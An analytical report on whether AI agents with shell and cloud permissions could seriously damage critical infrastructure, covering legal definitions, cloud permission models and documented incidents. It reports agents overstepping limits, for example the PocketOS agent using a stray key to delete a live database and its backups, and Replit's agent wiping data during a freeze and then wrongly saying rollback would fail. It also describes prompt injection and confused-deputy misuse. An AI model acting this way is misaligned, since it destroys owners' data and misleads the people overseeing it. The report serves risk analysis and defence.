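# Could AI agents with shell and cloud access seriously damage critical infrastructure?

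## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, connected to tools that let it act on other computers. Someone gives the agent a goal, and it chooses an action, carries it out, reads the result and chooses the next, until it reaches the goal or stops. Companies and public bodies use agents to run commands, administer servers, change databases and rent computing power. Many people worry that an agent with this access could disrupt power, water, transport, communications or emergency services.

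Six government cyber security agencies, from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, share the worry to some degree. In their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, they advise organisations to give agents only low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also write that agents increasingly support mission-critical capabilities in critical infrastructure and defence, so some organisations apparently already use agents for more than the guidance recommends.

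### An agent fixes a server

Suppose a water company has an agent look after the server behind its billing website, with the agencies' own sample goal, "minimise downtime for this server". At two in the morning the website stops loading and a monitoring program alerts the agent. The agent opens a shell, the command line through which a user or a program controls a computer, and checks the latest error messages, which show that the disk is full. It lists the largest files and finds that most of the space is taken up by old logs, the running record of what the server has done. The agent deletes the logs that are more than a month old, restarts the website's software and loads the page to check that it works. The repair takes half a dozen commands and perhaps two minutes, and the agent doesn't need to wake anyone.

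The language model in this story only produces text. A program passes each command the model writes to the server and returns the server's reply, which the model uses to write the next command. What the agent can do therefore depends on which commands the server will accept from it. Deleting the logs was the right repair, but the same command run on the neighbouring folder would have erased the customers' payment records. A destructive action is any command that deletes, disables or corrupts something in use, whatever the reason for it.

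If there had been no old logs to delete, the agent could have asked for a bigger disk, because the water company rents its server from a cloud provider. Such a request goes to the control plane, the interface through which customers create, change and delete what they rent. It succeeds only if the agent's account has the right cloud permissions, which determine the servers, databases and networks that the holder of an account or key may create, change or delete. Depending on how the company set up the account, an agent that can enlarge a disk may also be able to delete it. In the agencies' view, these permissions directly determine how much risk an agent brings.

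Everything so far took place in information technology (IT), the computers that handle data and business processes. The water company also has operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as its pumps, valves and chlorine dosing. A failure of the billing site stops customers from paying for a morning, but a failure of the pump controllers may leave them without water. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, draws a similar contrast between industries. When an AI model fails at a bank, a customer might get a needless fraud alert, whereas the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility might cut off power or water. This example somewhat understates the risk at banks, because a payment system can fail in worse ways, and finance appears on the official lists of critical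 infrastructure on both sides of the Atlantic.

### Which systems count as critical

The American definition dates from 2001, shortly after the September 11 attacks, and it is still law. As the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) recounts, Congress defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss would have a "debilitating impact on security, national economic security, national public health or safety". The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates their protection, names 16 sectors in CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*:

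- energy; dams; nuclear reactors, materials and waste; water and wastewater
- transportation systems; communications; information technology
- emergency services; healthcare and public health; food and agriculture
- financial services; government services and facilities; the defence industrial base
- chemicals; critical manufacturing; commercial facilities

The critical infrastructure sectors cover a very large part of the economy, and an asset can belong to one without being important to the country. A shop's web server, for example, is in some sense part of the commercial facilities sector, but its loss would not be a national problem. When the Department of Homeland Security tried to list the country's key assets, its database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and the department's inspector general found petting zoos and water parks among them. A later, stricter list held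 1,404 assets in May 2021, and officials put 88 of those in the top tier.

The Congressional Research Service reports that, partly because of such trouble, American policy has moved some way from protecting assets towards protecting functions. For a water system, the aim is now to keep the water flowing, and good design makes any single pumping station less critical. This view suits the question about AI agents better, because an agent could wipe a server without the public losing any service if a spare takes over.

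The EU directive on critical entities defines critical infrastructure as any asset, facility, equipment, network or system, or part of one, that is necessary for an essential service, meaning a service crucial for vital societal functions, economic activities, public health and safety, or the environment. The European Parliament counts eleven sectors within the directive's scope: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, public administration, space and food. Member States had until 17 July 2026 to identify the organisations whose failure would have a significant disruptive effect. In judging that effect, they must weigh how many people use the service, which other sectors depend on it, how severe and how long an interruption could be, the organisation's market share, the area affected, and whether users have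 an alternative.

The lists differ slightly. The European list includes space, which the American list does not, and only the American list gives emergency services their own sector. The American list may also grow. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reported in August that a nonprofit, Americans for Responsible Innovation, wants the government to add AI, and that the space and cloud computing industries have made similar cases for themselves. Cloud computing bears directly on agents, since a cloud provider's customers may include organisations in many other sectors. But power, water, transport, communications, health care and finance are critical by any definition, and they are enough to test the argument.

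### How much damage is serious

"Serious damage" here means deaths, lasting physical damage, or the loss of an essential service to many people for hours or longer. An overnight blackout across a city qualifies, but a web shop going offline for a weekend doesn't, however much its owner loses. Not putting a number on "many" is a weakness, though official definitions are no more precise. The European directive leaves any thresholds to each Member State.

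Two recent laws on AI draw lines of their own, and neither line falls in quite the same place.

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the EU's directive on critical entities.

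The argument depends heavily on what "irreversible" means. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which explains the duty to report serious incidents, treats a disruption as serious if, for example, it might threaten life by harming basic supplies to the population. To be irreversible as well, the disruption must cause damage that can't readily be repaired. The Commission's examples include physical infrastructure that needs rebuilding, contaminated water, soil or air, and essential records, such as patient data or civil registries, that nobody can reliably restore.

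If a region lost running water for four days before engineers restarted the pumps, the disruption would be serious but, on the Commission's draft reading, not irreversible, so it would fail the infrastructure test. The event could still be a serious incident on health grounds if an AI system's failure was a cause of even one death or an illness that put someone in hospital. It could also meet the infrastructure test if the failure contaminated the water supply or wrecked pumps that nobody could readily replace.

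A company's loss of a database normally falls short of the threshold. If a retailer's agent deletes its order records and the staff restore them from a backup the next day, nobody is hurt and no critical infrastructure has stopped. A permanent loss is less clear because the draft's property test is loose. The test depends on whether the damage leaves property unfit for its intended use, with a minimum of 5% of the purchase price, and the Commission does not say whether a database counts as property for this purpose. It also matters whose database it is, since a hospital's permanent loss of patient records is close to one of the Commission's examples of irreversible disruption.

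The draft also limits the causal link to cases in which people use the AI system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It is debatable how far this covers an agent that an outsider has turned against its owner. The reporting duty that the draft explains applies only to providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and an agent that tidies up web servers may not be one.

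California's SB 53, a law of September 2025 on the largest AI models, uses the term "catastrophic risk". In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the enacted text, the definition has two parts, and an event must satisfy both. The first is scale: a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The second is conduct. The incident must involve a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, that does at least one of the following:

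- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The loss of the retailer's database would be too small to qualify under California's law. The law counts intangible property, but few databases are worth a billion dollars. The four days without water would qualify only if they caused heavy deaths, injuries or property damage, and only if the model's conduct fitted the law's list. An agent that shuts down a water supply by mistake, while doing work its owner authorised, doesn't obviously fit any item on that list. Neither does an agent that a person directs closely through an attack, because the cyberattack clause requires the absence of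 meaningful human oversight. Both agents could do serious damage in the ordinary sense, so this report doesn't use California's threshold. Europe's threshold is also a poor fit, because a city may suffer badly from an outage that engineers eventually repair.

### Four premises

With these terms in place, the argument comes down to four premises.

1. AI agents hold, or can obtain, permissions to destroy or disable computer systems.
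2. Agents sometimes use such permissions destructively, through error, hijacking, human direction or the pursuit of a task beyond its limits.
3. Essential services depend on systems within the agents' reach.
4. Safeguards sometimes fail to stop or reverse the destructive action.

The words "can obtain" matter in the premise about permissions because an agent may have more rights than anyone meant to give it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe agents that get too much access because someone misconfigured an account, granted rights too broadly, or overlooked that one role inherits another's rights.

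The premise about destructive use covers four different cases. An agent may be wrong, for example by inventing a plausible answer about which server is the spare. An attacker may hijack it by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in an email or web page so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. A person may direct it to do harm. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does the maintenance and deletes the evidence. Or the agent may pursue a legitimate goal by means its owner would never have allowed. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates because they require restarts. The agencies made up these scenarios to illustrate the premise, so they are not evidence of how often such things happen.

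A power station may count as "within reach" if an agent can damage an IT system that the station's staff cannot work without, even if the agent cannot control the station directly. Some safeguards act before the damage, such as requiring a human to approve each deletion, and others act after it, such as backups. The argument holds only if both kinds fail for long enough that people go without the service.

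Someone could accept all four premises without accepting the conclusion. Because the premises are qualified by "sometimes", each might be true of different agents. The agents that make mistakes might work on online shops, while those that work for utilities might be unable to delete anything. Serious damage requires all four conditions to hold together in one chain of events.

To show that agents *could in principle* cause serious damage, a single believable chain of that kind is enough. To show that they are *likely to*, one needs to know how often such chains occur. The expected number of serious events in a year is roughly

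N × d × r × f

where N is the number of agents with dangerous permissions, d the share of them that do something destructive in a year, r the share of those actions that hit a system on which an essential service depends, and f the share of those hits that safeguards neither stop nor reverse in time. (This assumes at most one destructive action per agent per year.) Take some invented numbers. With 10,000 such agents, and with d at one in a hundred, r at one in fifty and f at one in ten, the result is 0.2 events a year, or one every five years. If d and r are each ten times smaller, the wait becomes 500 years. If they are each ten times larger, there are 20 such events every year. All three results are consistent with "could in principle", which is why that claim is so much easier to defend, and why it tells a water company so little about how much to spend on protection.

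The counterargument is that essential services already fail fairly often because of human mistakes, faulty software, bad weather and attackers who don't use AI. Agents may therefore add little to the harm that would happen without them, and how much people worry about agents should depend on that added harm, the marginal risk.

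## What a command line and a cloud account let an agent do

The premise about permissions is the easiest of the four to check, because the companies that sell agents publish what their agents are allowed to do. Two of the largest cloud providers, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft, sell agents that look after their customers' systems. AWS has AWS DevOps Agent, which it relaunched as AWS Ops Agent in December 2026, and Microsoft has Azure SRE Agent for its Azure cloud. Both work much like the water company's agent.

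### From text to a running command

Suppose the water company's billing website is down again and the agent sets out to restart the web server.

1. The model writes a restart command.
2. Depending on how someone set it up, the program around the model runs the command, refuses it, or holds it until a person approves.
3. If the program goes ahead, it sends the command to the server or the control plane with the credentials of some account. That account is the identity under which the command runs.
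4. The receiving system looks up what the account may do, and either carries out the command or returns an error.
5. The model gets the result and writes the next command.

When a system refuses an agent's request, the agent's loop continues. The model receives "Access denied" as text, like any other result, and may try another way to reach its goal.

Microsoft's training exercise *Optimizing Azure Reliability using Azure SRE Agent* lists the stages as detect, investigate, explain, propose, approve, execute and verify. AWS's programming reference page *ApprovalAction* covers the approval stage in more detail. The agent's run pauses, a person receives a request, and the run resumes once the person approves or rejects the action. The software around the model provides this pause. Shells and control planes normally don't have one, so a company that uses its own code to connect a model to a shell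 gets no approval step unless it writes one.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

An agent acts under whatever account its owner gives it. When a programmer starts an agent on their laptop, it commonly runs under the programmer's login and can do most of what the programmer can. The cloud providers' agents usually have their own accounts, which Microsoft calls managed identities.

An agent can also temporarily use an administrator's permissions. In Microsoft's example, a user asks the agent to scale up an application, but the agent's own account isn't allowed to change anything. The agent asks an administrator for permission to use their credentials, makes the change and returns to its own account. In a long investigation, according to Microsoft, the agent reuses those credentials for every operation in that task, though not for other tasks. An administrator who means to approve one restart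 may therefore be giving the agent their permissions for the rest of the investigation.

In December AWS announced a service that gives every agent, and every helper agent it starts, its own verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). This should make it easier to work out afterwards which agent did what, but it doesn't by itself limit what any of them may do.

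The receiving system checks every identity's permissions, not the reasons for its requests. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), which sets out a ready-made role for its agent, states that when a user or role makes a request, AWS consults the policy to decide whether to allow it. Policies can include conditions, such as a server's region or label, but no condition can test whether a deletion is a good idea. A request to delete last week's test database differs from a request to delete the live customer database only in the name it contains.

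The patching agent in the agencies' scenario could delete the firewall logs because its own permissions allowed it, even though the person who asked had no such rights. Security engineers call such an agent a "confused deputy", meaning a program that someone with fewer rights uses to do what they could not do themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that the resulting records look legitimate because a trusted agent did perform the action, which delays detection.

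A server carries out deletion commands without requiring a reason, whether they come from a human administrator or an agent. Organisations have mostly relied on administrators to hesitate before running such commands. An agent may or may not hesitate, and it can issue commands far faster than anyone can read them.

### One request can remove years of work

Someone with enough access to a company's cloud account can come close to deleting all its computing infrastructure with a line of text, which nobody could do to a machine room the company owned. To the customer, a rented server, disk or network is an entry in the provider's records, and the control plane adds or removes entries on request. AWS explains that a permission usually allows the operation of the same name, although some permissions cover several operations. An agent with permission to delete a database can therefore do so with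 one short request that names it, whether the database holds test data or twenty years of customer records. An agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a software company, with an authorised request of this kind.

Cloud customers often create servers, databases and networks together from a template. AWS calls the result a stack, and one request to delete the stack deletes everything in it by default. If the backups are in the same account, the same credential may be able to delete them too.

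Templates also help with recovery. A company that keeps its templates somewhere safe can recreate its servers and networks in perhaps an hour or two, but templates can't restore its records. The permanent harm from a hostile or mistaken request is therefore mainly to data, and the rest is an outage that lasts until somebody rebuilds the systems.

### Four powers and their limits

Running commands is an agent's most open-ended power, because a shell gives access to every program on the machine. The agent can change any file its account can change, and it can read any passwords or keys stored there, which may give it access to other systems. The usual safeguard is a sandbox, an isolated environment with few connections to important systems. According to AWS's *What's new* (2026), the code its agent writes during an investigation runs in an isolated virtual machine, and a proxy lets only read-only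 cloud commands through, so the code can't delete the customer's database. A shell on a live server has no such protection unless someone adds it.

Administering servers includes restarting and resizing them, updating software and changing the network. None of these deletes anything, yet any of them can cause an outage. In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, Takayama (2026) deliberately broke a demonstration system by removing a single firewall rule that let the application reach its database. AWS's agent planned how to restore the rule but could not do so, because AWS did not let it perform that operation. In a second test, the fault was in a network route. The agent proposed a new route, Takayama pressed "Approve", and the application recovered.

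Changes of this kind can usually be reversed, as long as someone knows what changed. AWS's *Document history* (2026) shows that since 2 December the company has documented repair plans that the agent runs one stage at a time, with options to stop the plan or roll back the changes.

Deleting databases does the most lasting harm, and AWS does not let its own agent do it. Takayama quotes the company's guide, under which the agent refuses to delete servers, databases and stored files even if its role permits the deletion and an operator approves it. AWS wants a person to do that with their own credentials. For other agents, cloud providers offer deletion locks, which make the control plane reject a deletion until someone switches the lock off. An account with permission to change a database's settings can often switch off the lock too, so locks protect well against careless requests but poorly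 against an agent that treats the lock as an obstacle to get around. Another approach is to keep the agent away from the live database. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026) describes an AWS feature, still in preview, that gives an agent an isolated version of the database for testing changes.

Provisioning compute means renting more servers, and its most obvious harm is a large bill. In a hypothetical case, an agent misreads a slow website as a shortage of computing power and rents 200 large servers at $40 an hour each at 6 p.m. on a Friday. By 8 a.m. on Monday, the company owes $496,000. An agent could also use rented servers for any other purpose, including running more agents or attacking someone else.

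Quotas are the firmest limit here. The provider caps how many servers of a given kind an account may rent, and the control plane refuses requests above that number. Billing limits are weaker. A typical cloud budget only sends a warning, which may come hours late because the provider needs time to add up the usage. A cap that stops the spending has to stop the services too, which a water company might find worse than the bill. ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026) describes spending limits that AWS announced in December, but they apply to the use of AI models, so they would not have stopped the 200 servers.

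Commercial pressure favors faster provisioning. In a speech covered in TechRadar's *‘We're building the foundation for the agentic era’* (2026), AWS head Matt Garman called agents "the new super users of our services" and said they need computing power within milliseconds. Takayama also reports, however, that AWS's own agent is restricted from launching a server that has its own permissions, because the agent could then use the server to get around its limits.

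For essential services, provisioning is probably the least dangerous of these powers. The main exception is when an agent uses up the company's cloud quota just as the company needs more servers, for example because a storm has sent many customers to its outage page.

### Counting the blast radius

A credential's blast radius is everything a person or agent could damage with it. In this example, the water company keeps twelve resources in one cloud account, and five services depend on them. The company has already moved the payment records from the web server to a database.

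| Service | Resources it depends on |
|---|---|
| Billing | web server, database, database backups |
| Outage notices | web server, customer contact list |
| Repair dispatch | server, database, database backups |
| Water-quality records | database, database backups |
| Pump planning | server |
| All five services | shared network |

The company could give the agent's credential a narrow role that lets it only restart and resize the billing web server. It could instead make the agent an administrator, which avoids having to work out what access the agent needs. A third option is a role that lets the agent change only the shared network.

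| | Billing-server role | Network role | Administrator role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources it can change | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Services it can stop | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Sets of records it can erase for good | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The narrow role can at worst stop customers from paying until someone restarts the server. An administrator can erase the billing, dispatch and water-quality databases and their backups, as well as the contact list, which never had a backup. Counting resources alone would be misleading, because the network role, like the narrow one, reaches only one resource but can stop all five services. That damage is temporary because the records are intact when the network returns.

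Suppose the company moves the three sets of backups to a second account that this credential can't reach. The administrator role can then change nine resources and still stop all five services, but the contact list is the only set of records it can permanently erase. The credential doesn't control the pumps in any of these cases, because their controllers are outside the cloud account. Losing the planning server would affect people's water supply only if the staff couldn't schedule the pumps without it.

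AWS greatly expanded the permissions in its agent's ready-made role in about two months. The first version, published on 23 June 2026, allowed ten named changes, such as updating a group of servers or modifying a database. None of the ten deleted a resource outright, but they applied to every matching resource in the account, and modifying a database can include switching off its deletion lock. On 19 August AWS replaced the list with permission for everything except nine services, mostly those that manage identities and accounts. An agent with the August role and no other restriction could delete all twelve of the water company's resources, but it could not create new users or widen its own permissions.

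AWS's own agent is restricted by more than its role, which the guide that Takayama quotes calls a ceiling. For each change that an operator approves, AWS issues temporary credentials with a second policy that covers only that operation and the resources it concerns. The agent can do only what both policies allow, so the damage it could do is closer to the scope of one approved change than to the whole account. The second policy can include only operations on a list that AWS maintains, which is why Takayama's firewall repair failed even though the role allowed it.

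This design seems sensible, but nearly all of its safety comes from AWS's service rather than the role. AWS lets customers attach the same policy to any user or role, so a company that attached it to its own agent would give the agent the policy's full permissions without the restrictions that AWS's service adds. AWS also didn't need customers' consent to replace the policy in August, because it checks requests against whichever version is the current default. Few customers can have noticed, as AWS didn't open the feature until 25 August, but an organisation that reviews a provider's role only once may be relying on a review of permissions that have since changed.

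### Agents that advise and agents that act

An agent with read-only access can tell an engineer which server is broken, but the engineer decides what to do. The agent can still mislead the engineer or leak secrets, but it can't delete anything. The risk of any deployment therefore depends mainly on whether the agent can write (create, change or delete) and whether a person has to approve each write.

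Both large providers start their agents with read-only access. At the end of 2025, AWS advised customers who wrote their own roles for its agent to include only read permissions. In August 2026 it added the ability for the agent to make changes to customers' systems. AWS leaves this ability off by default and records each approval under the name of the operator who gave it. According to AWS's documentation, by late November customers could connect an entire organisation's accounts to the agent, and it was available in a cloud region for American government work.

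Azure SRE Agent has two permission levels, which the customer sets for each group of resources. With Reader, the default, the agent can only view resources. With Privileged, which Microsoft recommends once the customer trusts the agent's behaviour, it can restart or scale systems directly. A separate setting controls whether it needs approval before acting. In Review mode the agent proposes an action and waits for approval, which only an administrator can give, according to Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*. In Autonomous mode, which Microsoft recommends for repeatable tasks, helper agents that the customer approved in advance act with no further approval. Microsoft therefore already sells an agent that can change live systems unattended, which is the capability the argument about critical infrastructure depends on. Microsoft's guides don't include figures on how many customers use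 Autonomous mode.

The customers the providers cite mostly use agents for advice. AWS quotes a United Airlines engineer describing an agent that investigates faults and supplies the steps to fix them. United carries more than 500,000 passengers a day and has over 500 AWS accounts. T-Mobile, the telecoms company, was running a pilot to find the causes of failures, and TP ICAP, which provides infrastructure for financial markets, was testing the agent's reviews of new software. AWS published these examples before its agent could change anything, so the companies may since have let it make changes. MarketBeat reports that Delta Air Lines' chief architect said at AWS's conference in December that the airline's agents work under human supervision. The architect also said that a switch can cut off an agent within seconds if its test scores cross a threshold.

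Organizations have an incentive to let agents do more. Western Governors University told AWS that the agent helped its staff resolve one disruption in 28 minutes instead of an estimated two hours. This is a single incident from a vendor's advertisement, and the two-hour figure is the customer's own guess. But if investigation gets that much faster, waiting for a person to wake up and approve the agent's action becomes a larger part of the outage, and some managers will want to remove the wait.

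There is little survey evidence on agents' access. In a survey published in April 2026 by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 76% of organisations reported sharp growth in non-human identities, according to ITPro, which gives no sample size. Non-human identities are accounts that belong to programs, including ordinary backup scripts, so the figure is weak evidence about agents and doesn't show how many of them have write access.

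None of these accounts comes from an electricity, gas or water company. Utilities may still use agents, since a vendor's customer page is unlikely to describe a grid operator's security arrangements, and the six agencies believe that agents increasingly work in critical infrastructure. But the agencies give no count, and N, the number of agents with dangerous permissions, remains unknown for the operators that matter most. A useful survey would ask utilities how many of their agents can write to live systems without approval for each change, and whether the same credentials also give access to the backups.

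## Destructive mistakes during authorised work

The best evidence for the premise about destructive use comes from accidents in which somebody gives an agent a legitimate task and it destroys something the owner wanted to keep. Journalists have covered several such accidents since the summer of 2025 in enough detail to reconstruct them. Much of that detail comes from owners who complained in public or from anonymous employees, and the companies involved sometimes give a different account.

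### Replit and PocketOS

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying out an agent from Replit, whose product builds and runs software from plain-language requests. His project was under a "code and action freeze", so nothing on the live system should have changed. Fortune reported that the agent nevertheless wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies from the live database. It then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. This was wrong, and Lemkin eventually recovered the data himself. He said afterwards that he should have challenged what the agent told him. An owner who believed it might give up on data that could still be recovered.

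Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company began automatically separating customers' test databases from their live ones, improved its rollback, and started work on a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything.

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before customers see them. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* both follow the account of the founder, Jer Crane:

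1. The agent ran into a problem with its credentials and could not continue.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage that PocketOS rented from a cloud provider called Railway.
3. It found a digital key to Railway's control plane in an unrelated file and used the key to request the deletion.
4. Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the live database and also its backups, so PocketOS lost both.

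An AI agent deleted PocketOS's production environment in nine seconds. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, PocketOS had meant the key the agent used for a limited purpose, but the key carried broad permissions.

The outage lasted about 30 hours. Some rental companies could not find bookings for people who had come to collect cars, and Crane spent a day helping the companies rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and emails. PocketOS worked from a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data, which took two days. Some accounts leave out this recovery. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in a public incident database, lists "significant data loss", but Railway told Live Science that it had restored the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent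 that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway now applies its 48-hour delay on deletions more broadly.

Crane blames Railway more than Cursor, while many people who replied to him online blamed PocketOS for trusting an agent with important work. Railway could probably have prevented the loss by asking for confirmation or keeping the backups elsewhere, and PocketOS could probably have prevented it by keeping a powerful key out of the agent's reach. But nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and it guessed that the volume belonged only to the test system.

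### The dispute over Amazon's outages

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending on Amazon's cloud, failed in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. Amazon and its critics agree that engineers were using Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, at the time, but they disagree about other parts of the incident.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report that relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers let Kiro make certain changes, that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated the tool as an extension of the engineer using it and gave it the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. A senior employee described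 at least two such outages, this one and another involving the assistant Amazon Q Developer, and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual commands. It called the interruption brief, without saying how long it lasted, and said no customer had asked about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. The company also says the claim of a second event affecting AWS is "entirely false". It had earlier told the newspaper that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, so the two sides may disagree only about what counts as an event affecting AWS.

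The two sides disagree much more about blame than about events. In its statement, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro chose to delete the environment, and the outage apparently required both that choice and the excessive permissions. Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems only after the outage. The Decoder finds this telling, but it seems weak evidence, because a company might well do the same after a purely human mistake. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment, but its statement has no figures that would help to show whether one would have. Both sides also have reasons to slant their accounts. Amazon sells Kiro, and Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that managers had set a target of 80% weekly use, which some employees may have resented.

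A similar argument followed in March 2026, when Amazon's retail website had four severe failures in a week. During the longest, shoppers could not check out or see prices and account details for six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites Financial Times and CNBC reports that an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents going back months. Someone removed the reference before the meeting about the document.

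Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon describes the cause as "unrelated to AI", even though the engineer was acting on an AI tool's advice. It also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI. But Roytburg quotes a senior vice president's plan to add "controlled friction" to changes to the most critical parts of the shop, and Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a temporary tightening.

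By Amazon's account, a person made the change in the retail case, so it provides little evidence about agents that make changes themselves. It does show that an agent with read-only access can contribute to an outage. Amazon's statement doesn't identify which of the four failures this was, so this evidence doesn't justify attributing the six-hour one to AI.

### Three ways to delete the wrong thing

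**Agents have mistaken live systems for test ones** at PocketOS and several times elsewhere. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, used Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation could not tell the live system from the duplicates it was supposed to delete. It erased the site's network, its services and a database with years of course records, which Grigorev later restored with help from AWS. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), published in July 2026 on a Russian security news site, reported that Claude Opus 5 had also mistaken a live database for a test one and that backups saved only part of the data.

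The mistake can be hard to spot beforehand. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* recounts a case from September in which a developer told Claude Code to repair copies of some files and leave the originals alone. The test folder contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led back to the originals. When the agent cleared out the folder, it followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. This story rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so it deserves less weight than the others, but the error is plausible. Engineers deliberately make test systems resemble live ones so that the tests are useful, which leaves an agent with few clues about which one it is in.

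Agents can do damage by taking a shortcut around an obstacle. The PocketOS agent couldn't log in, so it deleted the storage it treated as the cause. Kiro, if the Financial Times is right, rebuilt an environment instead of changing it. Rebuilding from a template is often the quickest way to repair a faulty server, but it does great harm when the deleted system holds records or has customers using it.

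**Users relied on written instructions as if they were technical limits.** Lemkin's project had a freeze, and the developer in the September case had told the agent to leave the originals alone. PocketOS had safety rules in its project settings, and the agent's own instructions forbade certain destructive commands unless the user asked for them. The model usually follows such instructions, but the database or control plane never receives them. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* quotes Crane's summary: "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing."

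Agents' apologies, which news reports tend to quote at length, are poor evidence of what went wrong. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked, and the one at PocketOS wrote, "I guessed instead of verifying." A model composes such explanations afterwards from the conversation, and Live Science points out that agents can also tell users what they want to hear. The permissions an agent had and the commands it ran are better evidence.

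### How often agents overstep in tests

Written instructions are still useful, and Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much they help in *Overeager Coding Agents*. They built 500 scenarios in which a user makes a harmless request and the agent has an opportunity to do more than the user wanted. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, and another is the only copy of the live system's passwords. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but three of the four products tested deleted the passwords.

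In about 7,500 runs that Qu and colleagues carried out with six models, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the model. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%, depending on which product ran it. In a set of paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt included a paragraph spelling out what it was allowed to touch, but overstepped 17.1% of the time when the researchers removed that paragraph. The rate depends heavily on how people set up an agent and what they tell it, and a company could probably lower it a good deal without waiting for a better model.

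Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied tasks closer to those of the water company's agent. They created 69 maintenance tasks, such as restarting a service, rolling back a release or silencing an alert, and based each on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. For each task they wrote 32 versions of the instruction, from fully explicit to very vague, for a total of 2,208 prompts. They ran five combinations of agent and model, using Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, and compared the system's state before and after each run.

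The agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of cases, either by acting on the wrong target or by doing more than the task needed. (The paper describes this range once as a share of all runs and once as a share of the runs in which the agent acted, so the rate over all runs may be lower.) Agents mostly chose the wrong target when the instruction named it vaguely, as in "the old one". More worryingly for critical infrastructure, they were almost as willing to act when the prompt made clear that the action would affect a shared or live system where nobody could undo a mistake. A human administrator would be expected to slow down in that situation.

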